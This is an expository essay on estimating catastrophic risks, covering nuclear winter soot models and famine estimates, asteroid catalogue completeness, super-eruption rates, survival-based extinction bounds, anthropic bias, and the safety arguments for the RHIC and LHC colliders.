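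The models of the 1980s could simulate only weeks or months, and most did not reach high into the stratosphere. According to *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023), new climate modelling of nuclear winter then stopped for about fifteen years. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a NASA model that reached 80 kilometres up and included a full ocean. They started it with 50 or 150 Tg of soot and simulated ten years. With 150 Tg the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C on average, and much of the Northern Hemisphere stayed below freezing in summer. The new finding was that soot lifted by sunlight into the upper stratosphere was still cooling the climate a decade later. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more detailed model and got similar results.

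The 150 Tg was an input to these runs, so the agreement between the two models supports only the later steps of the calculation. In 1990, Turco and colleagues estimated that a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact could produce 20 to 290 Tg, according to Cheung and colleagues. Most later work on a full-scale war nevertheless used 150 Tg, a conventional figure that readers can easily mistake for a measured one.

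### A hundred bombs on India and Pakistan

Robock and colleagues also modelled a much smaller war. In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), they assumed that India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, all on cities. Their colleagues had estimated that the fires would put about 5 Tg of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, the world cooled by more than 1 °C and the climate was disrupted for years, even though the bombs had less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. This result added regional nuclear wars to the global hazard, since people had generally thought of them as regional disasters.

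Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tested the assumption about lofting in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They simulated the fireballs, the spread of the fires and the rise of the smoke before calculating the effect on the climate. Their fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, not far below the earlier figure, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, and rain removed it. The cooling was small and statistically detectable for at most five years. When they started their climate model with 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got about the same cooling as the earlier researchers. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also attributes the difference in results to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

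Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong fire. Hiroshima burned in a firestorm, in which many fires merge, draw in air from all sides and drive a tall column of smoke. The Los Alamos fire had spread along a front through fuel modelled on a suburb of Atlanta. The critics raised four points, which Reisner and colleagues answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019):

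- Too little fuel: they ran new simulations with a range of fuel loads.
- Too much wind for a firestorm: they answered that their wind at ground level was 2.4 metres per second, which is slow enough for one.
- No heat from condensing water, which makes thunderclouds grow tall: they agreed that this needed more research.
- Only 40 minutes of fire: they answered that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises in that time.

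They conceded that no firestorm had formed in their original simulation, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. This argument is better than the suburban simulation because anyone can check it by surveying what those cities contain. The missing heat could increase or decrease the amount of soot that stays in the atmosphere, because it would push smoke higher, but the clouds that release it would also rain some of the soot out.

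A third group, led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, combined a model of individual smoke plumes with a global climate model in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). In the simulations, fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to ZME Science, but suburban fires had little or no effect. Robock and colleagues count this study among those that found very similar results to theirs, but only the results for dense urban areas match, while the suburban results support Reisner's team. The dispute is largely about how much fuel a bombed city would burn.

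Real fires give partial evidence about whether smoke from a nuclear war would reach the stratosphere. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke might reach the upper atmosphere and damage Asian harvests. Most of it stayed below about 6 kilometres, but separate burning wells do not make a firestorm. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 did reach the stratosphere and rose further as the sun heated it, so the lifting mechanism is real. The Australian fires put up about 0.9 Tg of smoke, only 2.5 percent of it soot. The India-Pakistan scenario involves 5 Tg of soot, more than 200 times as much.

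Both camps have institutional or political commitments. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons sponsored the Los Alamos study. Robock presented his results at the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and he and his colleagues are proud of having influenced it. Neither fact is evidence about physical questions such as how much fuel there is in Karachi.

### How soot becomes a death toll

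The most widely quoted death tolls come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They used the results of climate simulations in models of crops and fisheries to calculate how many people each country could feed in the second year after a war.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
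| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war centred on the United States and Russia. The often repeated claim that an India-Pakistan war could starve two billion people refers to a war fought with hundreds of 100-kiloton weapons, much larger than the one Reisner's team examined. Xia and colleagues took the amount of soot as given, so their work cannot help decide between the two camps.

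Their death tolls also depend on the assumptions that all international food trade stops, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. The calculations allot 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible in each country and nothing to everyone else. They use the 2010 population, 6.7 billion.

These assumptions alone account for nearly all the deaths in the 5 Tg case. Crops yield about 7 percent fewer calories, but because people eat animal feed, the world has 13.5 percent more food available than in 2010. The 255 million go hungry because, without trade, the food doesn't reach them. Even without a war, stopping trade in 2010 while feeding livestock as usual would have left about 5 percent of the world's population, or roughly 350 million people, without enough food. A 7 percent fall in world crops would still be larger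 than any since records began in 1961, and exporting countries might well stop exporting food, but the predicted famine depends mainly on whether governments respond that way.

Xia and colleagues found that at 47 Tg there would be enough food for the whole world if countries distributed it equally, all livestock grain went to people and households wasted nothing. If trade stopped and the table's other assumptions held, 2.5 billion people would have no food. At 150 Tg, crop calories would fall by about 90 percent, and eating all the food that households now waste would lower the number of people without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

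The researchers left out adaptations such as greenhouses, hardier crop varieties, seaweed and protein grown from bacteria, any of which would lower the toll. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light, which would raise it. No one has reliably estimated the size of these effects, with the partial exception of ultraviolet damage. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a 5 Tg war would cause about 5,300 to 9,800 additional skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over the following century. Finding another way that nuclear war kills therefore does not always change the total much, though the effect of the same radiation on crops remains unknown.

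### The National Academies report and later work

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested in 2021, covers everything from the choice of targets to economic collapse, except fallout. The committee did no modelling and gave no death toll. It judged that scientists understand the climate's response relatively well but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Because each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty grows with each step. The committee asked for a series of projects in which several groups run the same cases through different models.

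It also argued that earlier researchers had often assumed wars too large for present arsenals. In the largest of its four scenarios, countries use about half their stockpiles, or 2,000 warheads in all. Xia and colleagues assumed 4,400 weapons hitting cities in their scenario with 150 Tg of soot. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, 2,000 would produce about 68 Tg, or less if many of them hit silos and airfields. A total of 68 Tg would still exceed the 47 Tg case, in which 2.5 billion people had no food.

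The review did not end the disagreement, and Ross (2025) subtitled *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* "Scientists Are Divided". In later simulations by Cheung and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the soot disappeared in the first year, and what reached the stratosphere had an e-folding time of about three and a half years, less than half of Mills's figure. Some land warmed briefly in the first summer before the long cooling began. Their model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so other groups will have to check both findings. In 2026 Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated the standard 5 Tg of soot over the border between Ukraine and Russia. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia*, reports that the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, with falls of up to 5 °C in parts of Russia, and that the disturbance lasted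 around six years. Ranjithkumar's group, too, assumed the amount of soot that reached the stratosphere.

Surveys of buildings, large experimental fires and comparisons of smoke models would reduce the uncertainty about fuel, soot and lofting. But no experiment can show how many warheads a president would aim at cities, or whether Argentina would keep exporting wheat. A severity estimate for nuclear war should therefore be given with the war scenario and trade policy it depends on, though catalogues rarely have room for either.

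CISAC's announcement of a lecture by Toon, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives the range of published death tolls as "from none to Earth's population". The quantitative studies stop short of the upper end. Even in the 150 Tg case, Xia and colleagues found enough food for more than a billion people, and Australia and New Zealand suffered less than most countries. Extinction, or a collapse without recovery, would require something more, such as epidemics among the survivors or the permanent loss of industry, which none of these climate and crop models covers. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war within a century therefore depends on a judgement about recovery as well as on the effects of the smoke.

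## Asteroids and supervolcanoes, where missing entries can be counted

Asteroids are easier to study than a nuclear winter, which nobody has seen and researchers have to model. Asteroids already exist, and telescopes can find them one at a time. Astronomers keep a catalogue of near-Earth asteroids, whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, and can estimate how many are missing from it. Geologists use volcanic ash to catalogue eruptions and estimate how many are missing. The length of time humanity has survived sets an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has named.

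### Counting asteroids nobody has seen

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture-recapture. Astronomers can use it without marking anything, because they recognise an asteroid by its orbit. If the catalogue holds n₁ asteroids, and a new survey detects n₂, of which m were already in the catalogue, the total is roughly

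N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the catalogue holds 600 asteroids, and a new survey detects 200, of which 150 were already known. The catalogue contained 75 percent of the asteroids the survey detected, so the total is about 600 / 0.75 = 800. About 200 were therefore missing before the survey, although it found only 50 of them.

This works only if known asteroids are no more likely than unknown ones to turn up in the new survey. If another 300 asteroids are too dark for either telescope to detect, the true total is 1,100 and the catalogue was 55 percent complete, but the two counts would be the same. Surveys with a shared weakness overlap too much, which makes the catalogue look more complete than it is.

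Infrared telescopes are less likely to miss dark asteroids, which absorb more sunlight and give off more heat. Mainzer and colleagues (2011), in *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects*, used a NASA infrared space telescope that detected objects in the same way whether or not they were already known. It detected 428 near-Earth asteroids, and the survey discovered more than 130 new objects. These totals alone don't show that the catalogue was about 70 percent complete, because large asteroids are the easiest to see and were also the most likely to be in the catalogue already. Astronomers therefore calculate completeness separately for each size, and they simulate a population of asteroids to estimate what share of each kind the telescope would have detected.

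*Characterizing Subpopulations within the Near Earth Objects with NEOWISE* (2012) estimates how many asteroids above 1 kilometre with potentially hazardous orbits were missing from the catalogue. The telescope discovered only one new asteroid of this kind. It had about a one in seven chance of detecting any given one, so about seven were missing. With an estimated total of 160, the catalogue was (160 − 7) / 160, or about 96 percent, complete. The number missing had an error of plus or minus seven because it was calculated from a single discovery.

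### How complete the asteroid catalogue is

Mainzer's team estimated that 981 near-Earth asteroids are larger than 1 kilometre, give or take 19. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (Tricarico, 2016) combined nine surveys and got 920, give or take 10. The difference of 61 is well outside both margins of error and nearly as large as the number of these asteroids still undiscovered at the time. Part of the difference may come from how each defined the group, since Tricarico used brightness as a stand-in for size.

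Brightness is a poor guide to size. Astronomers calculate an asteroid's diameter in kilometres from its absolute magnitude H, a measure of brightness in which lower numbers are brighter, and the share p of sunlight that it reflects:

D = (1329 / √p) × 10^(−H/5)

Astronomers long assumed that an asteroid with an absolute magnitude (H) below 22 is larger than 140 metres. At H = 22, an asteroid that reflects 14 percent of the sunlight that hits it is about 140 metres across. But one that reflects 25 percent is only 106 metres across, and one that reflects 4 percent is 265 metres across, with more than 15 times the volume of the 106-metre asteroid.

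By 2023 astronomers thought they had found more than 90 percent of near-Earth objects larger than about 1 kilometre, according to *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023). They had found a much smaller share of those above 140 metres, which could devastate a region. *Modeling the Performance of the LSST in Surveying the Near-Earth Object Population* (2016) put that share at about 25 percent, and Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, put it at about 38 percent. At that pace, the share would be a little over 40 percent by late 2026. Grav expected NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building for this search, to raise the share to about 76 percent after five years of observation.

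These percentages depend on the estimated total, which has nearly doubled. In 2011, Mainzer's team estimated that there were 13,200 near-Earth asteroids above 140 metres, give or take 1,900. The planners of NEO Surveyor use 25,000. If 38 percent of those are known, that is 9,500 asteroids, or 72 percent of the 2011 total. If the newer figure is right, the 2011 margin of error was much too narrow, even though this is a field where researchers can measure completeness.

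Surveys have greatly reduced the estimated risk from the largest asteroids. An asteroid at least 1 kilometre across hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, according to a table in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). Without a catalogue, the best estimate of the risk is therefore 1 in 5,000 per century. But astronomers can calculate the orbits of known large asteroids about a century ahead, and none is on course to hit Earth in that time, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from asteroids missing from the catalogue. If the missing asteroids are typical in their chance of hitting Earth, the risk falls to 1 in 50,000 when the catalogue is 90 percent complete and to 1 in 100,000 at 95 percent.

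This estimate excludes comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only months before they arrive. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, also mention a faint possibility that surveys have missed a population of large, dark objects detectable only from the craters they left. These comets and possible dark objects make up the residual category of the asteroid catalogue.

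### The rise and fall of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of December 2024 and soon calculated that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The probability passed 1 percent on January 27, 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal asteroid warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability peaked at 3.1 percent and then fell to practically zero. That peak was the highest on record for any asteroid, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*.

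A simplified example shows why the estimated probability of an asteroid impact often rises before it falls. After a few nights of observation, astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line, say, a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3 percent of the line. More observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on the line, it now covers 3.2 percent of it, and the probability has more than doubled although the asteroid's orbit has not changed. As further observations shorten the line, Earth usually falls outside it and the probability drops to zero. If Earth stays on the line, the probability climbs towards 100 percent.

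The miss doesn't show that the 3.1 percent estimate was wrong, since only about one in 32 asteroids with that estimate should hit. Astronomers could check their method against many such cases, which is impossible for a probability of nuclear war.

In June 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a calculated 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon. It had become too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed it on February 18 and 26, 2026. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reports that it reflected as much light as an almond at the Moon's distance. The observations showed that it will pass about 21,200 kilometres above the lunar surface. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, states that they rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for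 at least 100 years. The asteroid is about 61 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but well below the 140-metre size that astronomers' surveys target.

### Super-eruptions and the gaps in the rock

For very large volcanic eruptions, corrections to the record have raised the estimated risk. Volcanologists measure an eruption by the mass it throws out:

M = log₁₀(mass in kilograms) − 7

A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least 1,000 billion tonnes of material. In 2004, Ben Mason and colleagues estimated that one happens every 45,000 to 714,000 years. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) shortened the estimate to 17,000 years, with a 95 percent range of 5,200 to 48,000.

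Mason's team had counted 42 super-eruptions in 36 million years. Erosion removes many deposits that old and later rock buries others, so the count is too low and the average interval too long. Rougier's team used a newer database and only the past 100,000 years, for which it lists 1,379 eruptions of magnitude 4 or more. If volcanoes erupt at a steady worldwide rate and geologists find every eruption, the running total should rise in a straight line. Instead it rises slowly at first and steeply towards the present, which shows that many older eruptions are missing. For each size, Rougier's team therefore used only the period in which the line looked straight, which was mostly the last 2,000 years for smaller eruptions and the full 100,000 years for those above magnitude 7.5. They discarded much of the data because they preferred a wide range to a biased estimate.

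Rounding had distorted the record too. Geologists had reported no magnitude for 163 eruptions, only a value on an older scale of whole numbers. For example, a 7 on that scale can mean any magnitude from 7.0 to 7.9, but the database listed it as 7.0, which made the largest eruptions look rarer. Other magnitudes seemed to have been rounded to the nearest whole number, so the team sorted eruptions into groups centred on whole numbers.

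After these corrections, the database still had a gap between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5. It listed four eruptions in that range, about a third of the number expected from a smooth curve through the other sizes. Rougier's team could think of no physical reason for the dip and concluded that geologists have yet to identify about eight eruptions of this size. Some of these may already be in the database with too low a magnitude. For instance, geologists had raised their estimate for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini from 7.1 to 7.3 after they included the material that had fallen back into the crater.

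The eight missing eruptions are inferred from the shape of a curve, and nobody has found their ash, so the evidence for them is weaker than the overlap between two asteroid surveys. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Deligne, Coles and Sparks, 2010) had reported that extrapolating from smaller eruptions did not match the geological evidence for the largest ones, and suggested that eruptions above magnitude 7 have different causes. If so, smaller eruptions are a poor guide to how often super-eruptions happen. Stephen Sparks worked on both that study and the one by Rougier's team. Rougier's team made corrections in both directions, and lengthened the interval for magnitude 7 to 1,200 years, from about 400 in several earlier studies.

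A more complete record of eruptions also improves safety less than a more complete catalogue of asteroids. Once astronomers find an object that could hit Earth, they can usually rule out an impact in the coming century. Finding more past eruptions gives geologists a better estimate of the average rate, but they still cannot tell whether the next super-eruption will come in 50 years or 50,000.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

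Snyder-Beattie's team avoided listing natural hazards at all. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes of every kind together bring extinction at a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, for example, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The table gives the yearly rates at which the chance of surviving that long would be one in ten or one in a million.

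| Record of survival | One in ten | One in a million |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years (older Moroccan fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

A rate of 1 in 87,000 per year is about 1 in 870 per century. The limit covers asteroids, eruptions, exploding stars, natural diseases and any other natural hazard, including those that Kaplan and Garrick would have put in the residual category. Compilers of later catalogues could use this limit to check their figures for natural hazards.

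Combined with Rougier's estimate, it also limits how deadly super-eruptions are. If one occurs every 17,000 years, *Homo sapiens* has lived through about twelve. If all natural extinction risk together is below 1 in 87,000 per year, at most about one super-eruption in five can cause human extinction. The record of the whole genus lowers that limit to about one in fifty. If super-eruptions have been more frequent than estimated, each one is less likely to end humanity.

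Fossils of other species give similar estimates. Estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. Human-like species typically lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, though *Homo sapiens* may have caused some of their extinctions. These lifespans are a useful check on the 2-million-year record when estimating the risk to our species alone, because the genus *Homo* survived that period while several of its species did not.

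The limit applies only to extinction. It would be consistent with a disaster 100,000 years ago that killed 90% of people but left survivors who recovered. The record also doesn't show whether an industrial civilization would recover, since none existed during almost all of that time. The limit also holds only if the hazards are no worse now than in the past, but air travel can spread a natural disease, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have a yearly chance of more than 1 in 1,000 of causing extinction, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, and possibly more than 870 times.

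### The objection that only survivors can look back

People can study the past only if their ancestors survived it, so perhaps a long record of survival shows nothing about the risk. Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the objection with a large eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Half of all possible histories have no eruption. Another 5 percent have an eruption with survivors, and in the remaining 45 percent nobody is left. Among histories with survivors, the share that contains an eruption is

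0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1/11

The true probability was one half, 5.5 times higher. The error grows as events get deadlier, and it has no limit for an event that certainly kills everyone. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records lead scientists to underestimate such hazards. They expect the problem to be worst where the evidence comes mainly from Earth's own past, as with super-eruptions. Astronomers largely avoid it when they count asteroids in the sky.

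Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that the bias is possible but argue that it is small. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years, and a species typically needs a million years to develop science. Almost all of the few species that succeed will do so early, after about 1,000 years. Their scientists would see a short history, so humanity's 200,000-year history is still evidence against such a high extinction rate. In the simplest of their four models, where science can arise by chance in any year, the correction raises the rates in the table by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. They find this implausible because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

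Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each of n periods, and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of a history with k eruptions, all of them survived, is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The term for survival, q^k, does not contain p, so it makes no difference to which value of p fits the record best. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, as it would be for a coin. Ćirković and colleagues include the same expression in the general version of their model.

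We can test this with the numbers from their example. Suppose survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. If p is one half, the probability of this history is about 0.0005. If p is 1/11, it is about 0.039, or 72 times as high. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would produce, but their survival through 11 periods is also evidence that the rate is low. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

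The disagreement is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Someone who takes their existence as given before looking at the record will keep the 5.5-fold correction. Thomas replies that a Martian studying Earth, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, can treat Earth's survival as ordinary evidence, and that a human with the same facts should reach the same conclusion. He admits that this last step is contested, because philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on the event. The dispute matters little for the survival limit. Thomas would leave the figures in the table unchanged, and Snyder-Beattie's team would raise them by less than a factor of two unless science requires a nearly fixed amount of time to develop.

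### Hazards that technology has yet to create

Neither method works for hazards that people have not yet invented. Capture-recapture requires a population that already exists and two surveys that search it independently. If two lists of existential risks had 12 entries each and shared 10, the calculated total would be 12 × 12 / 10, or about 14. But compilers read each other's lists, which makes the overlap too large and the total too low. Even two independent lists from 1925 would both have lacked nuclear weapons. The calculated total leaves out hazards that neither list could have included, just as it leaves out asteroids too dark for either telescope.

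The survival limit depends on how long people have lived with a hazard. For nuclear weapons that is 81 years, from 1945 to 2026, so the formula behind the "one in ten" column rules out only yearly extinction rates above about 1 in 35, which nobody proposes. For a technology that does not exist yet, t is zero and e^(−μt) equals 1 whatever the rate, so the formula rules out no rate at all. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore rely on judgement to argue that human-made risks are greater than natural ones. They take President Kennedy's remark that the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was at least one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction. The result for 1962 is about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes, but both inputs are guesses.

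## The Large Hadron Collider and the chance that a risk calculation is wrong

Humanity's long survival is no evidence that a new technology is safe. Particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, are a partial exception, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. The same fear returned before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Physicists replied with calculations that put the risk close to zero, and critics asked how far anyone can trust a probability that small.

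### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Critics and physicists discussed three possible disasters.

- Strangelets are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary atomic nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and perhaps grow until it had converted the whole planet. According to Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, this would leave a ball about 100 metres in radius.
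- A microscopic black hole could swallow the Earth if it lasted long enough and grew fast enough. In Einstein's theory gravity is far too weak for the LHC to make one, but it might be strong enough if space has extra dimensions.
- Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A violent collision might push a tiny region into a lower state, and the resulting bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

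The worry about strangelets began in July 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek answered a letter in *Scientific American* about black holes at RHIC. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) recounts that he was trying to calm fears, but he mentioned strangelets, and newspapers took up the idea. Brookhaven's director then appointed a committee that included Wilczek. Its report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), listed four conditions for a strangelet disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last, collisions would have to produce them, and their charge would have to be negative. The committee considered each condition unlikely.

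### Collisions in nature

Physicists did not want to rely on theory alone, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly hit the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimate how many have hit with at least the energy of an LHC collision. They multiply the rate per square centimetre by the Earth's surface area and its age in seconds:

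5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC's two largest detectors were to record a total of about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays have already caused more than 100,000 times as many equivalent collisions on Earth, and about a billion times as many on the Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area.

The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because two beams that meet head-on can leave their products almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and its products keep moving forward at close to the speed of light. A fast black hole without electric charge would pass through the Earth and leave, and a fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit other nuclei. The Earth may therefore have survived cosmic rays only because fast products are harmless. This difference in speed does not weaken the comparison for vacuum decay, since a bubble would expand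 however fast the colliding particles were moving.

### The bounds for RHIC

Busza's committee used the Moon as evidence, because it has no atmosphere and cosmic rays strike iron in its soil directly. Dar and colleagues pointed out that this argument would not hold if collisions made only strangelets that were slow relative to the colliding pair, because those made on the Moon would move fast and break up, while those made at RHIC would survive.

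They replaced the Moon with collisions between two cosmic rays in space, a few of which meet almost head-on. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a dangerous strangelet had to be below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year:

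2 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) showed that their bound on the risk does not support this conclusion. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

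Busza's committee made a similar mistake. In the first version of their report, they wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" for a case in which the evidence from the Moon allowed a risk of about 1 in 10,000 over RHIC's ten years. Kent later guessed how this had happened. If RHIC were going to make one dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e^(−10,000), practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 1/e, or 37 percent, chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

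After Kent's criticism, the committee dropped the phrase, recalculated the bounds and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. It now relied on the theoretical arguments, which it considered sufficient. According to Kent, in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

### What counts as an acceptable risk

To check whether the bounds would be good enough without the theoretical arguments, Kent multiplied them by a world population of 6 billion. The supernova bound, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the committee's revised bounds from the Moon, 10⁻⁵, allows up to 60,000. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and Kent argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the same expected number of certain deaths. Álvaro De Rújula called this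 multiplication "absurd".

Kent also compared the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the chance of killing about five people below one in a million per year. An equally strict rule for the whole world population would require a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or 10⁻²² if it also counted future generations.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from a large asteroid impact, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 people a year just because far more die of natural causes. Others told him that he had ignored the benefits of research. He partly agreed, but said that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible.

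Kent's argument defeats the claim that the bounds were sufficient by themselves. It doesn't show that RHIC was dangerous, because a bound is only the highest risk that the evidence allows. He wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

The bounds also depended on assumptions that could fail. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent considered strangelets that last for an hour, which could start a disaster on Earth but would decay in space long before they became part of a star. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the bounds also ignored the survivors' bias that affects the record of eruptions. They corrected for this bias by using the Earth's age. If planets seldom lasted, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. With this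 correction, they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² per year.

### Black holes and the LHC

In 1999 Busza and colleagues dismissed in a few paragraphs the possibility that RHIC could create a black hole. They calculated that gravity at RHIC would be at least 10²² times too weak and called the necessary conditions "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001 two teams of theorists calculated that the LHC, then under construction, might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions (Johnson 2017, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*).

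A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted in the 1970s. Nobody has observed this radiation, and in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned whether it happens. CERN commissioned more work, and in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a much longer analysis with three layers of argument. Ellis and colleagues based their report on it.

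- Black holes should decay. Even without Hawking radiation, one made from colliding particles should be able to turn back into such particles.
- If they do not decay, they should keep their electric charge, because the process that would remove it depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, where billions of them would have collected without any visible effect.
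- If they neither decay nor keep a charge, either they grow so slowly that the Earth is safe for billions of years, or they grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even fast, uncharged black holes, and astronomers see very old ones.

Johnson writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004. Ellis and colleagues still use it, but their conclusion no longer depends on it.

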